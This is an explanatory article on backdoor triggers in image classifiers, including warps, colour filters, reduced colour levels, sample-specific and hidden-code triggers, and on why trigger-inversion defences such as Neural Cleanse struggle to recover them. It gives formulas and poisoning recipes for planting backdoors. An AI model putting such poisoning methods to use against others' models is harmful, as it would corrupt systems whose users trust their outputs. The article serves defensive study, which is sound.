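# Recovering backdoor triggers that are not fixed patches: warping, filter, sample-specific and feature-space triggers in image classifiers

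## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does inverting one mean?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as kinds of traffic sign. Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled example pictures rather than following written rules, and this makes tampering possible. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the network. The network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a picture has been changed in a particular way, called the trigger. Trigger inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the trigger from the finished network without having seen a triggered picture.

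In the standard early example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a recogniser for US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it. The network made that mistake on about 90% of the stop signs with the square, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

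A sticker is the simplest kind of trigger. Others warp the image, recolour it, change it faintly all over, or change different pixels in each image. We can write any of these as a function F that turns a clean image x into a triggered image F(x). A backdoor works when the network f assigns x its true class y and assigns F(x) the attacker's target label yₜ, that is, when f(x) = y and f(F(x)) = yₜ.

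A backdoor, as *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines it, requires a tampered network, and the attacker can apply the trigger to arbitrary pictures. Adversarial examples, the better-known weakness of neural networks, can fool a network that nobody has tampered with, but each one relies on a small change computed for that particular picture.

### A classifier in two parts

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, the colour intensities of its pixels. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function. The results, called the layer's activations, are the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels.

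Trigger inversion papers usually split the network into two parts. The first part, A, runs from the pixels to the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers apply the same small filters all over the picture). Its output for a picture x, written A(x), is the picture's features, and the space of all possible values of A(x) is the feature space. The second part, B, is the head, which turns the features into one score per class, written B(A(x)). The network predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-18, the 18-layer network used in most of the tests, a small picture has 8,192 features in the set-up of *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

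The head receives only the features, not the pixels, so a trigger can change the answer only by changing the features. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

### How a backdoor gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds triggered copies of a fraction of the training pictures to the training set and gives the copies the target label. In ordinary training, the model then learns to link the trigger to that label, because the trigger is the best clue to the label on those pictures. Gu and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the set was enough on handwritten digits. Some attackers poison only pictures that already belong to the target class and leave the labels unchanged, so that anyone checking the data finds no mislabelled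 pictures. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this "clean-label" variant, along with attacks that edit the weights after training.

A supplier who controls the training has more options. The customer may have outsourced the work, or downloaded a ready-made network to adapt. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the supplier can poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, but cannot change the network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers). The customer tests the network on held-out pictures and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. This test does not protect the customer, because the held-out pictures carry no trigger. On clean pictures, the error of the backdoored digit networks was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and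 sometimes lower.

Most attacks in this literature are all-to-one, meaning that the network gives every triggered picture the same target label. In an all-to-all backdoor, the wrong label depends on the true class. Usually class y is sent to class y + 1, and the last class to the first. Gu and colleagues trained a digit network this way, and it labelled more than 99% of triggered pictures according to this rule. An inversion method that searches for one change sending every picture to the same label therefore has the wrong objective for an all-to-all network, unless it treats each starting class separately.

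### What the defender has

The defender in this literature receives a finished network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, explains that defenders start there because organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, often with little or no view of the training data. The report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computation.

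The defender can read all the weights, so they can compute how any small change to a picture would alter the scores. They also have some clean pictures with correct labels, but don't know the trigger, the target label, or whether there is a backdoor.

The number of clean pictures meant by "a few clean images" varies between methods. Of the methods in later sections, FeatureRE (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*) and UNICORN (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023, *UNICORN*) use ten per class, which is 100 pictures for a dataset of ten classes. BTI-DBF (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*) uses 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 pictures on the same dataset. *Checkerboard* (2026) also uses 5% when it tests BTI-DBF. BAN uses 1% for detection and 5% for repair.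 A good result with 2,500 pictures doesn't show that a method would work with 100. In the FeatureRE tests, detection got much worse with fewer than ten pictures per class and hardly improved with more.

Three sources of pictures recur:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, horses and trucks.
- GTSRB has about 39,000 training pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes.
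- The ImageNet subsets contain photographs from 100 or 200 of the classes in a much larger collection, typically at 224 × 224 pixels; which subset varies from paper to paper.

### Inversion as a search

Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights, inversion holds the weights fixed and adjusts a change to the pictures. The defender picks a candidate label and starts from an arbitrary change F. The defender then measures how far the network is from giving F(x) that label for clean pictures x, and alters F step by step to reduce the gap.

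The search must limit F. Otherwise, F could replace every picture with a photograph of the candidate class, which would work on any classifier, backdoored or not. The methods differ mainly in how they limit F.

Neural Cleanse, the first of them, assumes that the trigger is a small patch. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe it with a pattern t, a full-sized picture of colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The triggered picture is

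(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the picture, where it is 0 the picture stays as it was, and in between the two blend. For a candidate label yₜ the search is then

minimise over m and t:  L( f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), yₜ ) + λ·|m|

across all the clean pictures x. The first term, L, is the loss, which is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to yₜ. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels that the pattern covers, and λ sets the price of each. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

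The defender repeats this mask-and-pattern search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. If one mask is far smaller than the rest, a small change is enough to make the network give any picture that label. A backdoor has this effect, so the defender flags the network and takes that label as the target.

Wang, Yao and colleagues judge whether a mask is far smaller than the others using an anomaly index, which is the mask's distance from the median size divided by a measure of the typical spread. They flag a label when its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. Their six backdoored networks all scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The scan requires one search per label, and took 5.2 hours on a face recogniser with 1,283 people.

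The search finds a trigger that works, but it may not be the one the attacker planted. On a traffic sign classifier, the planted trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search returned a mask of size 14.7 in the same corner. On a face recogniser, the planted trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, and the search returned a mask of size 311 elsewhere in the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for such differences. The size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor does not need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour.

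All of this assumes that one mask and one pattern work for every picture. That assumption fits a sticker, but not a warp, a colour filter or a trigger that changes from picture to picture, and the later methods replace it in different ways.

### What the measures count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target label. Researchers use it to show that a backdoor works and, after a repair, that it no longer does. ASR counts only errors that produce the target label, so if a repaired network assigns a triggered stop sign to some third class, the attack counts as a failure even though the answer is still wrong. ASR also covers only the trigger being tested, so a low rate for the attacker's original sticker doesn't rule out that some other change still sets off the backdoor.

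Benign accuracy is the share of clean pictures that the network classifies correctly. It doesn't show whether a network has a backdoor. The all-to-all backdoored digit network of Gu and colleagues misclassified 0.48% of clean pictures, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. Its main use here is to measure how much a repair harms the network's normal performance, since one could lower the ASR simply by ruining the network.

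The inverted-trigger success rate is the ASR of the trigger that the defender recovered. In the UNICORN tests, Wang and colleagues measure it on pictures not used in the search, which guards against a trigger that works only on the few pictures the defender searched with. High values are expected, because the search optimises for this rate. In the Neural Cleanse tests, every recovered trigger exceeded 97.5%, slightly better than the attackers' own, including the one in the wrong place. A high value also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the network. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which are weaknesses that a network learns from accidental regularities in its training data, such as cows always standing on grass, and that an attacker can exploit in much the same way.

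To compute feature distance, a tester applies the recovered trigger and the real one to the same pictures and measures how far apart the results are in feature space. Only a tester who planted the backdoor can do this. Xu, Huang and colleagues use feature space rather than pixels because many different pixel changes can set off the same backdoor. The distance is hard to interpret on its own. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse had a distance of 0.09 against both a clean-label attack and a sample-specific trigger, whose pixel changes differ from picture to picture. It found the right target label every time against the first but in only 18% of trials against the second. Distances are also not comparable across attacks. BTI-DBF found the right label every time for both a patch and the sample-specific trigger, yet its distance was 7.81 for the patch and 0.03 for the sample-specific trigger.

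The target-label identification rate is the share of trials in which the label inferred from the recovered trigger is the attacker's real target. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different targets, ran each method five times on each, and took the label that the network gave most often to the recovered images. Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. They call the result a "detection success rate", which is misleading because every network in the test had a backdoor, so the rate does not measure false alarms. A method can also identify the right label without recovering the trigger accurately. BTI-DBF scored 100% on the Blended attack, which lays a faint second image over the whole picture, but in *REFINE* (2025) the pattern it recovered for that attack differed significantly from the planted one.

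Detection accuracy is the share of networks, clean and backdoored, that a method classifies correctly, so the meaning of a score depends on the mix of networks. In the FeatureRE tests on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks for each attack, so a method that flags nothing scores 50%. K-arm, an older patch search, scored 50% against colour filters because it missed all 20 backdoors. Xu, Liu and colleagues report clean networks in a separate row, so a method that misses every backdoor scores 0% on the backdoored networks. The separate row also makes false alarms easier to see. UNICORN flagged all 20 ResNet-18 networks with a warping trigger, but it also flagged 6 of the 20 clean ones. Both layouts count a flagged backdoored network as correct even if the method flagged it because of the wrong label.

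## How do warping, filter, sample-specific and invisible triggers change an image?

A patch leaves most of a picture unchanged. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this older kind of trigger by putting a white square 20 pixels wide on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. The square covers 0.8% of the picture. Most of the triggers below change nearly every pixel, usually by a little.

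In the formulas, x is again the clean image and F(x) is the triggered image. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255.

### Laying a pattern over the image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second picture k into the whole image:

F(x) = (1 − α)·x + α·k

The blend ratio α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger pattern shows in the image. At α = 0.2, a pixel value of 100 blended with a pattern value of 200 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise, and found that the noise could have a higher α before people noticed it. An attacker can use a low ratio in the poisoned training images, which somebody may inspect, and a higher one when attacking the trained model, because a stronger pattern activates the backdoor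 more often. Chen and colleagues doubted that a trigger covering the whole image was practical in front of a real camera, so they used a pair of glasses for that case.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a wave of light and dark. Later papers call this trigger SIG. It is F(x) = x + v, where the pixel in row i and column j of an image m columns wide receives

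v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf / m)

The shift in brightness doesn't depend on the row number, so it is the same for every pixel in a column and produces vertical stripes. On traffic signs, the attack used a strength of Δ = 20 and f = 6 waves across the image, so a pixel value of 100 ends up between 80 and 120. On a sign 32 pixels wide, the wave is zero at every eighth column, which leaves 4 columns unchanged and shifts the other 28. For handwritten digits, which have plain dark backgrounds, the attack used a ramp that brightens the image steadily from left to right.

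The wave adds the same numbers to every image, whereas the change a blend makes depends on the image. A blend moves each pixel value x a fixed fraction α of the way towards the pattern's value k, a change of α(k − x), so a bright pattern changes a dark pixel more than a light one. But the pattern and α stay the same for every image, and researchers count both triggers as fixed patterns.

### Recolouring the image

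A photo filter applies one recolouring rule to the whole picture. *TAD* (2021) describes a filter as changing the colour value of every pixel. The size of the change depends on the pixel's original colour. For example, a filter that halved blue values would lower a value of 200 by 100, but a value of 20 by only 10. Liu, Lee and colleagues used Instagram filters as triggers in *ABS*, and the UNICORN tests of Wang and colleagues include three of them: 1977, Kelvin and Moon.

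A filter changes an image enough to destroy much of what a network needs to find the true class. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, tested filtered pictures on networks that had no backdoor. One traffic-sign network, 97% accurate on ordinary pictures, recognised 35% of the filtered ones, and three CIFAR-10 networks recognised between 30% and 35%.

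Cheng and colleagues' trigger, DFST (deep feature space trojan), gives each picture the look of a sunset. They produced it with a CycleGAN, which learns to translate pictures between two collections without matched examples. One network turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures, and another turns them back. Two more networks check whether each result could belong to the collection it imitates. Training also requires a picture translated to the other collection and back to stay close to the original, which helps preserve its content. The training used 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the ordinary pictures from each class. The trigger F is the trained network that adds the sunset look, so it can't be written as a formula shorter than the network itself.

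The networks without a backdoor recognised between 55% and 88% of the sunset pictures. Eight of the nine networks did better on these than on the filtered pictures, and the exception was the one trained on ImageNet.

Although DFST is called a "feature space" attack, it changes pixels, like every other trigger in this section, and the attacker does not edit activations inside the network. Cheng and colleagues use the term for any attack in which the difference between the triggered image F(x) and the original x varies from image to image. They acknowledge that this definition also covers the older pixel attacks.

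Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, recolour much more gently, by reducing the number of levels that a colour value can take. An ordinary image stores each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. The trigger keeps only d bits and moves each value to the nearest remaining level:

F(x) = round( (x / 255)·(2ᵈ − 1) ) / (2ᵈ − 1) · 255

The default is d = 5, which leaves 32 levels about 8.2 apart. For a value of 100, 100/255 × 31 = 12.16, which rounds to 12. Scaling back gives 12/31 × 255 = 98.7, or about 99, a difference the eye cannot see. Rounding never moves a value by more than about 4, but it moves most of them, because only 32 of the 256 possible values already sit on a level. The attack worked well at up to 6 bits. At 7 bits the success rate fell because the change was too small for the network to learn reliably.

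Rounding can turn a smooth patch of sky into visible bands. To hide them, the attack adds Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to unprocessed neighbours. In a flat area of value 100, most pixels become 99, but the accumulated error pushes roughly one in six up to the next level, 107, which keeps the average at 100.

### Moving the pixels

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image instead of recolouring it:

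F(x) = W(x, M)

M is the warping field. For each pixel of the new image, it holds two numbers, which give how far across and how far up or down to look in the original for the colour. W does the looking up. Where the point falls between pixels, W takes a weighted average of the pixels around it. The attacker makes M once, as follows:

1. Lay a k × k grid of control points over the picture and give each a random shift, with both of its parts between −1 and 1.
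2. Divide all the shifts by their average size and multiply them by a strength s.
3. Fill in the shifts between the control points with a smooth curve, so that neighbouring pixels move together.
4. Cut back any shift that would reach outside the picture.

With the default settings (k = 4 and s = 0.5), 32 random numbers determine the whole trigger. If the field is in pixels, as the description implies, the control points move by an average of half a pixel along each axis. Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible when k was below 6 and s was below 0.75.

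If a pixel has the value 100, its right-hand neighbour has 140, and the field points half a pixel to the right, the pixel's new value is 120. If the neighbour also had the value 100, the pixel would not change. The field therefore alters the edges of objects and leaves plain areas unchanged, so the pixel changes differ between an image of a horse and one of a truck even though M is the same for both.

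The backdoor is tied to this particular field. When Nguyen and Tran disturbed the field at random, their CIFAR-10 network still classified 93.55% of the pictures correctly, compared with 94.15% of clean ones. The trigger also worked when photographed, despite Chen and colleagues' doubts about whole-image triggers. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack succeeded on 96%.

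### Making a trigger for each image

A warp, a filter or a rounding rule is a single recipe for all images. In an earlier attack, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator network that takes an image and produces a mask m and a pattern p for that image alone:

F(x) = (1 − m(x)) ⊙ x + m(x) ⊙ p(x)

This is the patch formula from the previous section, except that the mask and the pattern now depend on x. The patterns look like coloured marks on the picture. Nguyen and Tran call them unnatural and leave making them less noticeable to future work. The trigger still worked on 98.76% of CIFAR-10 pictures after they were reduced to 3 bits of colour, a much coarser version of what BppAttack does.

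Without an added constraint, the generator produces the same pattern for every image, and the attack becomes an ordinary patch attack. Nguyen and Tran prevent this with a diversity loss, which divides the distance between two images by the distance between their triggers. The loss is large when different images get similar triggers, so training pushes the triggers apart. They also train the network to classify an image correctly when it carries a trigger made for a different image.

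The cross-trigger test checks whether triggers work only on the images they were generated for. The tester takes an image and adds a trigger generated for another image, picked at random. If the trigger has no effect, the network should still assign the image its true class. It did so for 88.16% of images on CIFAR-10, 95.25% on handwritten digits and 96.80% on traffic signs. Borrowed triggers therefore succeeded on at most 11.84% of CIFAR-10 images, and some of those are ordinary mistakes, since the same network misclassified 5.35% of clean images. When Nguyen and Tran left the cross-trigger condition out of training, accuracy on this test fell to around 10% on CIFAR-10, which meant that a trigger made for one image worked on almost any other.

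ISSBA, an attack by Li and colleagues, hides a message in the image instead. An encoder network takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a similar picture with the string written into it as faint noise. The encoder is trained together with a decoder network that has to recover the string, which favours noise that a machine can read but a person can hardly see. The encoder fits the noise to each picture, even when the string is the same. The settings come from StegaStamp, a system for hiding links in photographs. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes a trigger built in a similar way.

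ISSBA's noise can be more visible than the label "invisible" suggests. On ImageNet pictures, the largest change to any single value averaged 83 levels out of 255. The overall distortion that Li and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels, well above the 4 that BppAttack's rounding allows. They write that the pictures still look natural, but Wang and colleagues, in the BppAttack paper, see an unnatural "black fog" in an ISSBA example. Distortion scores do not reliably predict what people notice. A faint blended square scored much better than ISSBA in the same comparison, yet Li and colleagues found it quite obvious on dark backgrounds.

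Li and colleagues ran their own version of the cross-trigger test, counting how often noise made for one image set off the backdoor on another. It did so 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on a set of celebrity faces. They suggest the rate for faces may be higher because faces resemble each other. The attack also worked on images of pure random noise, so the encoder doesn't require a recognizable picture.

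### Three meanings of "sample-specific"

Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two different images receive different triggers. Other authors use "input-aware", "input-dependent" or "dynamic", but the terms cover three different things.

WaNet, BppAttack and the photo filters apply the same transformation to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. The input-aware attack gives each image its own trigger, and training makes that trigger fail on other images. ISSBA hides a code in noise specific to each image, but its training does not prevent that noise from working on other images.

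To recover a WaNet trigger, a defender has to find one warping field. The input-aware attack has no single pattern, so the defender has to find the generator that makes the patterns. ISSBA meets the formal definition of sample-specific, but on faces the noise from one picture would work for nearly all the others.

"Dynamic" is also used more loosely for triggers that vary from one use to the next without depending on the image. The simplest technique in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), for example, draws its triggers from a preset distribution.

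### What people can see

The best evidence on visibility comes from two tests with the same design. In the WaNet paper, Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 traffic signs with their triggered versions and asked 40 people, who had first learned how each attack worked, which pictures had a trigger. Guessing would be wrong half the time. People were wrong on 28.0% of pictures for WaNet and on at most 7.7% for the four older triggers. They spotted WaNet most often on signs where a circle was not quite round or an edge curved slightly. Wang and colleagues repeated the test for BppAttack, and people were wrong on 30.9% of pictures for WaNet and 49.4% for BppAttack, which is close to guessing.

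People were wrong about Barni and colleagues' stripes on only 2.6% and 2.2% of pictures in the two tests, although the researchers had called the stripes almost invisible. Knowing what to look for probably helped, so someone checking a training set without warning would presumably miss more. A warp is also easier to spot on a sign than on, say, a dog, because signs have regular shapes. Neither test included filters, DFST, the input-aware attack or ISSBA, so for those the table's last column is based on the researchers' own descriptions and the size of the changes.

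| Trigger | Share of pixels changed | Does the change depend on the image? | Can a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | Nearly all | Slightly; the pattern itself is fixed | Yes (5.7% and 4.7% wrong answers) |
| Sinusoidal stripes (SIG) | About 88% on a 32-pixel-wide sign | No | Yes, if told what to look for (2.6% and 2.2% wrong) |
| Photo filter | Nearly all | Yes, on its colours | Yes |
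| Sunset style (DFST) | Nearly all | Yes, on its colours and content | Yes, though it can pass for natural light |
| Warp (WaNet) | Most, mainly along edges; flat areas stay the same | Yes, on its edges and textures | Sometimes (28.0% and 30.9% wrong) |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | Nearly all, by a few levels | Yes, on its colour values | No (49.4% wrong) |
| Input-aware | Those under the image's own mask | Yes; a generator makes a trigger for each image | Yes |
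| Hidden code (ISSBA) | Nearly all | Yes; the encoder fits the noise to each image | Disputed |

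## Why does searching for one mask and one pattern fail on these triggers?

Neural Cleanse and the methods built on it search for one mask and one pattern that make the classifier give every picture the same label. This search can fail in three ways. There may be no mask and pattern that reproduce the trigger. There may be a pair that does, but its mask is too large to be caught by a test for small masks. Or the search may find something else that produces the same label, such as an ordinary feature of the target class.

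Researchers still use the search despite these problems. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes a backdoor for pretrained image networks, runs Neural Cleanse as a check and ranks the classes by the size of the recovered mask.

### Triggers that the formula cannot express

The formula (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t computes each pixel's new value using only its old value and the mask and pattern at that position. A warp instead takes each pixel's colour from a neighbouring position.

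Take a picture of four pixels in a row, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The trigger shifts everything one pixel to the right and repeats the first pixel:

- [0, 0, 1, 1] becomes [0, 0, 0, 1]
- [1, 1, 0, 0] becomes [1, 1, 1, 0]

The third pixel must end up as 0 in one picture and 1 in the other. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires m·t = 1, so the mask and the pattern must both be 1 at that position. But a mask of 1 replaces the original pixel with the pattern, so the third pixel becomes 1 in both pictures.

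Choosing a different mask doesn't help. An all-white row [1, 1, 1, 1] stays white when shifted, so its third pixel stays at 1, while the third pixel of [0, 0, 1, 1] goes from 1 to 0. No rule that uses only a pixel's old value and position can produce both results, because those inputs are the same in both rows.

WaNet's smoother warp has the same property. Nguyen and Tran say it resists Neural Cleanse because warping is a different mechanism from the patch blending that the search assumes. They say their input-aware attack resists it because no single small pattern should activate the backdoor on every picture.

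A colour filter that changes each pixel based only on that pixel's value has a better chance of fitting the formula. At each position, the formula is a straight line with slope 1 − m, where m is the mask value. Since m lies between 0 and 1, so does the slope, and the formula can lower a picture's contrast but never raise it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the filter 1.2x − 0.1 raises contrast by making dark pixels darker and light pixels lighter. Matching its slope of 1.2 would require a mask value of −0.2, which the search does not allow.

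One mask and one pattern also can't reproduce a filter that halves the blue values and leaves red and green unchanged. Neural Cleanse uses one mask value per pixel for all three colours, but this filter needs a mask of 0.5 for blue and 0 for red and green.

Even SIG's sinusoidal stripes don't fit the formula exactly. They add a fixed number to each pixel, which is a line of slope 1. That slope requires m = 0, and a mask of 0 changes nothing. Mask-and-pattern search still does well on stripes in the test results below, so the fit doesn't have to be exact as long as the recovered change is close enough for the network to react to it.

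### Triggers too large for the size test

Some filters do fit the formula. The filter 0.8x + 0.1, which lowers contrast, is the same as a mask of 0.2 everywhere with a uniform grey pattern of 0.5:

(1 − 0.2)·x + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8x + 0.1

The problem is that this mask covers the whole picture. On a 32 × 32-pixel image it sums to 1,024 × 0.2, or about 205, compared with 9 for the mask of a 3 × 3 patch.

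Neural Cleanse flags a label only when its mask is much smaller than the median. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the masks Neural Cleanse recovered on CIFAR-10 averaged 51.59 for 50 clean networks and 8.89 for 50 networks with a 3 × 3 patch backdoor. A mask of 205 would be above the median, so the test would ignore it however unusual it was.

In practice, the search would probably not return that mask. The size penalty favours any smaller mask that works, and a mask of size about 52 is enough to push pictures into a class even when the network has no backdoor. If the search returns a mask of about that size for the target label, the label does not stand out from the others.

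According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Neural Cleanse in effect looks for the smallest adversarial patch, one that makes the network give the chosen label whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. That works as a backdoor test only if such patches are large in clean networks and triggers are small. *Blind Backdoors* notes that the papers proposing these defences never stated this assumption.

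Even for patch triggers, finding a small patch that sends most images to one class doesn't always mean that someone planted a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took a publicly available ImageNet classifier with no planted backdoor and found a patch that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The patch covered about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, while the planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. They found at least one such natural trigger in all 56 normally trained models they studied, which included some language models.

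A small natural trigger can make a clean network look backdoored in the size test. If several labels in a backdoored network have small natural triggers, the attacker's label no longer stands out.

### Searches that end somewhere else

The search accepts any pattern that produces the target label with a small mask. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues argue that the features of the target class therefore compete with the trigger. For example, if the target is "aeroplane", adding a wing-like shape also moves images towards that label. If the shape needs a mask not much larger than the trigger's, the search may return the shape instead of the trigger.

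Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 networks with patches of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels. Neural Cleanse classed 7 of them as clean, and TABOR, a variant that adds penalties on the trigger's shape, classed 8 as clean. Xu and colleagues believe that class features caused these errors, but their direct evidence is an example picture of the recovered triggers.

Their other results fit the explanation. Against Latent Backdoor, an attack with a 4 × 4 patch, the masks from Neural Cleanse averaged 19.71, compared with 40.78 on clean networks of the same type. That gap is much narrower than the one between 8.89 and 51.59, and Neural Cleanse missed 4 of 15 networks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the test covered so few networks and used a different architecture from the earlier one.

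Both older methods missed all 15 networks backdoored with the input-aware attack. The masks from Neural Cleanse had an average size of 0.0. A mask that sums to zero leaves every picture unchanged, so the search had found no trigger at all, not even a wrong or oversized one.

Xu, Ersoy and colleagues argue that the search fails because Neural Cleanse mainly adjusts the mask and barely changes the random pattern it starts from. But *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* describes the search as adjusting the mask and the pattern together, as the original formula also requires.

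The two accounts may be compatible. Changing the pattern at a pixel has an effect proportional to the mask's value there. Once the size penalty has pushed the mask close to zero, changing the pattern hardly affects the loss, which leaves little information for improving the pattern. A poor starting pattern can then stay poor, even though the method is nominally optimising it.

Xu and colleagues' method, Universal Soldier, uses the same formula but a better starting point. It first computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that pushes most images towards the chosen label, and then refines it as a mask and a pattern. It flagged all 15 input-aware networks and identified the correct target each time.

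This counts against the explanation that no single pattern can exist for an input-aware backdoor. Some single change evidently distinguishes the target label in these networks, although the attacker's triggers differ from image to image. One mask and one pattern may therefore be enough to detect the backdoor, if the search starts in the right place, even if they cannot reproduce those triggers.

The search can also fail by finding too many solutions. In a test on a vision transformer, *DF-LoGiT* (2026) found that the mask-and-pattern objective had many spread-out solutions for arbitrary labels, so ranking the labels by mask size no longer identified the target.

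### What the patch methods recover

The UNICORN paper has the most direct comparison of patch methods across kinds of trigger. Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, TABOR and K-arm on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, giving each method ten clean images per class. K-arm uses Neural Cleanse's formula but divides the computation among the labels more efficiently. The table shows how often the inverted triggers succeeded. The attackers' own triggers all succeeded more than 95% of the time.

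| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (3 × 3 pixels) | 92.4% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| Blended pattern | 90.8% | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 89.7% | 91.3% | 86.9% |
| 1977 filter | 63.6% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.5% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| Moon filter | 73.9% | 72.9% | 68.0% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.9% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 55.8% | 59.8% | 49.0% |

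These methods work better on fixed patterns than on other triggers, and mask size alone can't explain the difference. A pattern blended at a ratio of 0.2 needs a mask that sums to 205, the same as the filter above, yet the methods do about as well on blends as on patches. This is probably because a blended pattern is the same in every picture, so the search can pick out a few of its pixels and make them stronger, whereas a filter has no fragment that looks the same in every picture.

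The low rates are also far below Neural Cleanse's 99% target for the pictures used in the search. Either the search never reached that target on these networks, or it found triggers that worked better on those 100 pictures than on new ones.

Detection fell further than the success rates. Wang and colleagues used 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks for each of three attacks:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | TABOR |
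|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| 1977 filter | 52.5% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 67.5% | 72.5% | 50.0% |

A score of 50% is again no better than flagging nothing. Neural Cleanse flagged 19 of the 20 networks with a patch but only 2 of the 20 with the filter. It also flagged 1 of the 20 clean networks, so its result on the filter is close to useless. The recovered trigger's success rate of 63.6% sounds much better, but it means little without a comparison.

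Wang and colleagues also tried to improve Neural Cleanse by keeping its formula and adding a term from UNICORN, which requires the recovered trigger to keep working when most of the network's inner activations come from a different picture. The success rate rose from 63.6% to 70.4%, but detection accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 55.0%, or one more correct answer in 40. The triggers recovered by UNICORN, which are not limited to masks over pixels, succeeded at least 94% of the time on all eight attacks. The formula therefore seems to be the main obstacle for filters.

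### Why the search partly works on a warp

The triggers recovered for WaNet worked on more than 60% of pictures, even though WaNet looks like the clearest case of a trigger that no mask and pattern can reproduce. The four-pixel example shows that a mask and pattern can't copy the warp exactly. But the search can still partly succeed by finding a change that makes the network react to some images, though not all, as it does to a warped picture.

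Wang and colleagues point out that networks learn triggers inaccurately, so a change similar to the planted trigger can also set off the backdoor. They observed that networks learn patches more exactly than warps, filters or reduced colour levels. A fixed pattern of faint lines might therefore resemble the effect of a warp in many pictures and set off the backdoor in them.

WaNet trains the network to ignore warps other than the chosen one, so a pattern that only roughly imitates that warp should often fail to trigger the backdoor. If a recovered pattern works, it might have nothing to do with the warp and might instead rely on class features or a natural trigger, as it could in a clean network.

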